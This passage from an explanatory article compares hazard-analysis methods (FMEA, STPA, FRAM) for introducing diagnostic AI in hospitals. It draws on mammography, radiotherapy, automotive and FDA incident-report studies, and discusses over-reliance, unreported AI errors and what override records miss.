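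The study prompted the students with eight broad headings, such as patient safety, finance and staff, rather than using FRAM, SHERPA or guidewords. The students collected 87 risks, which the researchers reduced to 23 by removing duplicates and less relevant entries. A small group then proposed 51 remedies.

The most revealing risk, mentioned earlier, was that a lone radiologist might overlook notes about symptoms such as a lump, written by the radiographers who take the mammograms. If each radiologist overlooked one note in 10, two reading independently would both overlook only one in 100. Even if the AI read the images better than the second radiologist, it might not replace this safeguard, because the symptom may not be visible on the mammogram.

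An analyst who defined the second reader's job as "detect cancer on images" would miss this. The staff knew about it because they wrote or used the notes. The proposed remedy was for radiographers to set a marker in the image archive that sends such cases to a special list.

Staff also foresaw more pressure on the remaining radiologist, who would know that nobody else could catch the AI's mistakes. They worried that new mammography machines or software updates might make the AI less accurate, and that junior radiologists would get too little practice. The remedies included practice readings for juniors and regular checks for changes in the distribution of AI scores. The researchers also suggest monitoring how often each radiologist agrees with the AI, which could reveal over-reliance if the hospital also knew when the AI was wrong.

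The study recorded what staff expected before the change, but did not test whether the risks occurred or the remedies worked. No patients took part. The head physician, the research leader and an IT manager chose the remedies, so no radiographer helped to decide on the marker that radiographers would have to set. This remedy remains work-as-imagined until someone observes whether radiographers set the marker on a busy morning.

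### What these methods cost

Access to staff is often the main obstacle. Sujan and colleagues describe a FRAM study of blood sampling in four Scottish hospitals that used 50 sets of observations and 15 interviews. Another FRAM study, on dental varnish for children, used interviews with 43 people. The Swedish sessions took only about five hours of staff time in total, excluding later work on remedies, but nobody observed the radiologists at work.

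Interviews take less effort than observation, but they record what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. When Covid restricted access to a surgical emergency unit, one FRAM team relied mainly on interviews and workshops. In the intensive care study, the clinicians who described the work were members of the research team. Radiologists may sincerely but wrongly report that they check every unflagged scan, so an analyst has to watch them or examine the software's records to find out whether they do.

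FRAM models can also become too large to use. The final model in the dental study had 33 linked activities, and Sujan and colleagues warn that models can overwhelm the people who are supposed to learn from them. Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM* that analysts have many choices about what to include, so two analysts may draw different models of the same work.

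The effort doesn't guarantee a specific remedy. The surgical study suggested more opportunities for informal discussion between departments, a recommendation that could apply to almost any hospital. In the dental study, the researchers could not tell whether asking dentists about the obstacles would have led to similar recommendations. The blood-sampling team proposed seven improvements, but changes in staff and priorities prevented the hospitals from fully introducing them.

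FRAM, like STPA, does not rank its findings. An analyst may record that an activity varies without estimating how often or by how much. To rank activities, a team studying brain surgery built a simulation that scored how strongly variation in each one affected the others, then discussed the highest-scoring activities first. A hospital with less time could limit the model to one decision, such as whether to report an unflagged scan, and use its records to see how often the AI result arrives after the radiologist has opened the images.

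## Evidence that the newer methods find more

Supporters of STPA and FRAM say that these methods find hazards that FMEA misses. Whether a hospital should switch depends on whether a method finds hazards that others miss, whether different teams using it reach similar results, and whether the hazards it predicts occur. A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, a team that listed every conceivable hazard would miss very few, but few of the hazards it listed would occur.

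Hagiwara and colleagues did not compare their STPA of diagnostic AI with any other method, so the closest evidence comes from radiotherapy, cars and container ports.

### Comparisons in radiotherapy

TomoTherapy machines treat cancer with a radiation source that circles the patient. An Italian team of physicists and oncologists published FMEAs of TomoTherapy in 2013 and 2015. *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment* (Yamaguchi and Thomas, 2019) applied STPA to the same kind of machine and compared the results with those of the FMEAs.

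STPA produced 99 unsafe control actions, and the FMEAs had produced 104 failure modes. Yamaguchi and Thomas prefer STPA because it gave more causes, as in the case of a patient who receives someone else's treatment. The FMEA listed this once, with the cause "lack of attention". STPA led to five scenarios:

- The patient has a similar name to another patient, or the intercom connects to the wrong room.
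- The patient cannot hear the question or does not speak the operator's language.
- Nobody tells the operator about a late change to the schedule.
- The operator thinks a colleague has already checked the patient's identity.
- The intercom is broken.

These scenarios are more useful than "lack of attention" because each suggests a remedy. One proposed requirement would keep the machine locked until staff scan a wristband that matches the treatment file.

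The comparison was uneven. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Leveson advised on the research. The FMEA was already public, and the paper mentions no attempt to keep its results from the STPA analysts. The paper also gives full scenarios for only one unsafe control action, the one about the wrong patient. An FMEA team that spent as long on that failure might have found the same causes.

The paper's comparison section also appears to mislabel 30 failure modes from the FMEA results as causes. It gives 74 failure modes and 30 causes, but Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, list 74 failure modes for the first FMEA and 30 for the second.

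The same review includes an earlier comparison by Pawlicki and colleagues (2016) on radiosurgery, a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy. FMEA gave 132 failure modes, and STPA gave 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios. Leveson co-authored the study, which, according to Foote and colleagues, concluded that the two methods should not be expected to give the same results.

### Comparisons by separate analysts

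Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that STPA's developers had taken part in earlier comparisons. They ran their own comparison on a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. One researcher had already done the STPA, and another did the FMEA from the same documents without reviewing the STPA results. The researchers estimated that both analyses had taken about the same time.

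STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. The paper reports that 13 were common to both, 9 came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA. But its list of matches shows 11 that came only from STPA, because two broad STPA hazards each matched two narrower FMEA ones. For example, only STPA identified unnecessary automatic braking, and only FMEA identified a failure to switch back to manual braking.

Even these figures depend on judgement. The STPA list includes wrong input from the object detection system, and the FMEA list includes an erroneous radar and camera, which are parts of that system. These look like the same problem, but the paper counts each as unique to one method.

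Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods gave similar results, although STPA described causes in more detail. Neither method found a hazard involving human error, possibly because the system needs little human input, so the study is weak evidence about diagnosis. It also had only one analyst per method, so it cannot separate the method's effect from the analyst's.

*Hazard analysis of an autonomous container handling system* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with HAZOP, the guideword-based method, on driverless vehicles that share port roads with people and trucks. Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP. The teams exchanged some ideas while agreeing on what to analyse, then worked separately for similar amounts of time. They found mostly similar scenarios, but STPA helped more with hazards that arise when the system works as designed, because HAZOP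 looks for departures from the design.

| Comparison | Older method | STPA | Conclusion | Tie to STPA's developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawlicki and colleagues | FMEA: 132 failure modes | 83 unsafe control actions, 472 scenarios | STPA found a broader set of causes | Leveson was a co-author |
| Yamaguchi and Thomas | FMEA: 104 failure modes | 99 unsafe control actions | STPA found more causes | Thomas co-wrote the handbook |
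| Sulaman and colleagues | FMEA: 21 hazards | 22 hazards | Similar results | None apparent |
| Heikkilä and colleagues | HAZOP: no count | No count | Mostly similar scenarios | None apparent |

STPA did better in the two studies that involved its developers. Those were also the two studies of hospital work, where people and machines interact constantly and STPA should have the greatest advantage. Four studies are too few to tell whether the developers' involvement or the hospital setting explains the result.

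### Why a longer list may not be a better one

The methods count different things, so their totals are not comparable. One failure mode with five causes can contain the same information as five causal scenarios with one cause each.

Many entries may also describe problems that staff already have under control. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a newer machine that adjusts the radiation beam as the tumour moves. They found 108 unsafe control actions and 595 causal scenarios. Hospital staff then rated how interesting each scenario was. A scenario was interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to the tracking system, or if it was hard to prevent. Staff rated 440 scenarios as uninteresting, and the team pursued only the top 61. Of those, 27 concerned actions directly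 connected with the tracking system, the main subject of the study.

The other scenarios may still have been valid. The analysts had deliberately ignored existing safeguards, so many scenarios described events that a safeguard already prevented. Listing them lets a hospital check whether those safeguards are adequate, but the staff learned far less than the figure of 595 suggests.

A list can also grow because it covers less serious harm. Foote and colleagues found 496 unsafe control actions in their radiotherapy workflow. They linked these to delays or stress on the workflow 448 times and to incorrect radiation 262 times, with some actions counted under both. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent misdiagnosis could collect hundreds of entries about late results and duplicated work but miss the case of a careful radiologist who changes her mind because of the AI.

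### Whether different teams agree

Two teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust each did an FMEA on the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They described the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that the teams would have prioritised different problems.

Small differences in scoring can change the ranking. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives the example of two failures that both have a risk priority number of 192. The first has severity 3, probability 8 and detectability 8, and the second has severity 8, probability 3 and detectability 8. Adding one point to severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216.

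The overlap of 17 also allows a rough estimate of how much both teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it found 34% of all the failures that existed, there were about 147 in total:

Estimated total = 50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed 83 different failures, so they would have missed about 64. The formula assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. But both teams probably found the obvious ones, which would make the estimate too low.

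This result weakens the case for STPA from the head-to-head studies. The second FMEA team added 33 failures to the first team's 50, an increase of 66%. In the car study, STPA added 11 hazards to FMEA's 21, an increase of 52%. The percentages are not directly comparable because the systems were different, but the FMEA result shows that a second team can add many new entries without a new method. To show that STPA itself makes the difference, researchers would have to compare it with a second FMEA by a fresh team.

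There is less evidence on whether different STPA teams agree. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, had people apply STPA or one of two other systems-based methods twice, then tested how consistent each person's results were and how well they matched a reference. STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods and did not differ significantly between them. Different teams could agree even less, since they would also bring different knowledge.

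Published STPAs of the same machine vary in how many unsafe control actions and scenarios they list. The review by Hindmarsh and colleagues includes two STPAs of Halcyon, a radiotherapy machine. One lists 144 unsafe control actions and 385 scenarios, and the other lists 110 and 254, although Pawlicki worked on both. For another machine, Ethos, the review includes one STPA with 119 unsafe control actions and one with 18, while Foote and colleagues found 496. These analyses had different aims and drew the control structure in different detail, so the gaps do not measure disagreement directly, but they do make the number of entries a poor measure of how thorough an STPA was.

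To test whether FRAM teams agree, researchers would have to compare the links between activities as well as the activities, since two teams could name the same activities but disagree about how variation spreads between them.

One remedy is to combine several people's analyses. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied another method that Hulme and colleagues tested. Individual analysts did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. Experts also judged that some of the "false alarms", meaning risks that were not in the reference, could be real. An analyst can therefore score worse for finding a risk that the reference left out.

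### Whether the predicted hazards occur

Shebl and colleagues also checked the two antibiotic FMEAs against three years of incident reports from the same NHS trust. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Neither team had listed missed doses, the most common type of incident, which accounted for seven of the other nine.

The scores did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly thought them unlikely to recur. The teams usually scored severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, but the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or staff may have reported only a small share of what happened.

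A hospital can test predictions about a diagnostic AI before any patient is at risk by planting AI errors in a simulation, as Nealon and colleagues did with radiotherapy plans. To compare methods, researchers could ask several teams per method to list the problems they expect, then record what goes wrong when clinicians use the AI. Suppose 20 different problems occur, and one team predicted 18 of them in a list of 300 while another predicted 15 in a list of 60. The first team missed fewer problems, but only 6% of its predictions came true, compared with 25% of the second team's. A hospital with little time might reasonably prefer the shorter list.

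A simulation can show that a hazard is possible, but not how often it would occur in practice, because the researchers choose which errors the AI makes.

### Early studies in real clinics

A hospital can next test its predictions in the first small study with real patients. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline from an international group of experts, sets out what researchers should report from such studies of AI decision support. The list includes errors by the AI and its users, how often clinicians agreed with the AI, whether its advice changed their minds, changes to the workflow, and how users' performance develops with practice. The hospital could compare these observations with its hazard analysis and add whatever the analysis had missed.

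DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline, so following it does not make a study large enough to detect rare hazards. If a hazard never occurs among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For example, if 300 patients have no serious missed bleeds, the true rate could still be about one in 100.

### What override records leave out

Once the AI is in routine use, the hospital can record how often clinicians override it. A change in this figure is hard to interpret alone, as this invented example of 10,000 cases a year shows:

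| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 500 | 500 |
| AI errors that clinicians overrode | 300 | 150 |
| Correct AI results that clinicians overrode | 200 | 100 |
| Total overrides | 500 | 250 |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 60% | 60% |
| AI errors that clinicians accepted | 200 | 350 |

Overrides halve, and managers might conclude that the software has improved or that staff have learned to trust it. Checking whether the overrides were justified would not reveal a problem, because 60% are justified in both years. But clinicians accept 150 more AI errors in the second year. To detect this, the hospital would also have to review a sample of cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed, using later scans, biopsies or a fresh reading by someone who has not seen either answer.

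Hospitals cannot assume the software company will do this. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, report that vendors do not always monitor their products after sale, even though EU law requires it. They add that researchers tend not to publish failed uses of AI, so one hospital may repeat another's mistakes. The software can also change after a hospital tests it. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of how AI errors reach patients, cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received version updates.

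### Reports to the FDA

The FDA collects reports of medical device problems from manufacturers, health professionals and patients in a database called MAUDE. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, submitted over about six years. Actual harm occurred in 16% of them.

The researchers separated problems with the device, which made up 93% of the reports, from problems with how people used it, which made up 7%. The use problems, however, were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. Many of the device problems came from the data the software received, such as poor images, rather than from the algorithm.

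In one example from Macquarie University, people having a heart attack used a home heart monitor that reported a "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor could not detect heart attacks and was not intended to, but some users delayed seeking help because of the result. The reading may have been correct, but the users mistook a normal rhythm for a healthy heart.

The fourfold difference does not prove that use problems are inherently more dangerous. Manufacturers have to report some malfunctions even if nobody was hurt, but a doctor who misreads an AI result without harming the patient has little reason to report it. The use problems that reach the database may therefore be more serious than those that go unreported.

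Many reports also lack basic details. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports about devices that use AI. The AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and another 148 had too little information to tell. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the present system is not sufficient to assess the devices' safety and effectiveness.

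The way the database classifies reports adds to the difficulty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts recalls into 27 broad types of device problem, one of which is software. Even a correct "software" label does not show whether the clinician would have made the right diagnosis without the AI. The database also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the number of reports.

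### Errors that nobody reports

An AI error is least likely to be reported when the clinician accepts it. Suppose the software misses a small bleed and the radiologist, reassured, reports the scan as clear. The patient collapses a week later and goes to another hospital. The doctors there find a large bleed on a new scan and may have no reason to look at the old one. If they do, they attribute the miss to the radiologist, because the report does not mention the AI. The first hospital's record shows that the radiologist and the software agreed, which looks like evidence that both were right.

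If she had noticed the bleed, she would have known that the software had missed it and could have reported the error. Incident reports therefore overrepresent the errors that clinicians catch. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave a wrong final answer in about two-thirds of the cases where the AI was wrong. If radiologists did the same and reported every AI error they noticed, the hospital would learn of only about a third of the AI's errors, and those would be the ones least likely to have harmed a patient.

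A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a predicted hazard is rare. Hospitals can find some of the unreported cases by checking what the AI showed at the time for patients who were diagnosed late, provided they keep its original output.

### Replacing FMEA, combining methods or running trials

Some specialists want to replace FMEA. In an editorial quoted by Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, Wong and Pawlicki argue that FMEA rests on a model of accidents "known to have limited effectiveness when applied to complex systems". Their argument is theoretical, and the studies described here do not show that hospitals using STPA harm fewer patients. In the car study, FMEA found eight hazards that STPA did not. Replacing FMEA would also mean retraining staff. Hindmarsh and colleagues report in their review that 75% of published hazard analyses in radiotherapy used FMEA and 10% used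 STPA.

*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites studies of ships and robots that recommend using STPA together with an older method. It also cites a comparison of STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and FRAM on automatic brakes, in which each had advantages and disadvantages. This fits the partial overlap in the car study. FMEA's scores can also help a team choose among STPA's many scenarios. However, both antibiotic teams used FMEA, and they too would have found more by combining their lists, so some of the benefit of a second method may come from having more people look.

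The third proposal is to spend less time on analysis and more on trials with clinicians. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for an STPA like theirs. In the same time, 50 clinicians could each spend four or five hours diagnosing cases with an AI that is sometimes wrong, not counting the time needed to prepare the cases. Such a trial could measure how often clinicians accept the AI's errors, which no hazard analysis can do.

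Trials can also test remedies. After their STPA, Foote and colleagues introduced a team meeting before each treatment, a written note afterwards and a review by a second physicist. They believe these steps reduced the impact of unsafe actions, but could not measure the effect on error rates because the workflow was changing at the same time. Testing matters because the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the measures recommended in published analyses tended to add to departments' workload. If a randomised trial showed that one of three new checks made no difference, the hospital could drop it.

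A trial can test only the hazards its designers have thought of. Staff in Stockholm feared that a lone reader might overlook the radiographer's note about a lump. Researchers who gave radiologists mammograms and AI results on a screen would learn a lot about over-reliance, but they would miss this hazard unless someone had first asked the radiographers.
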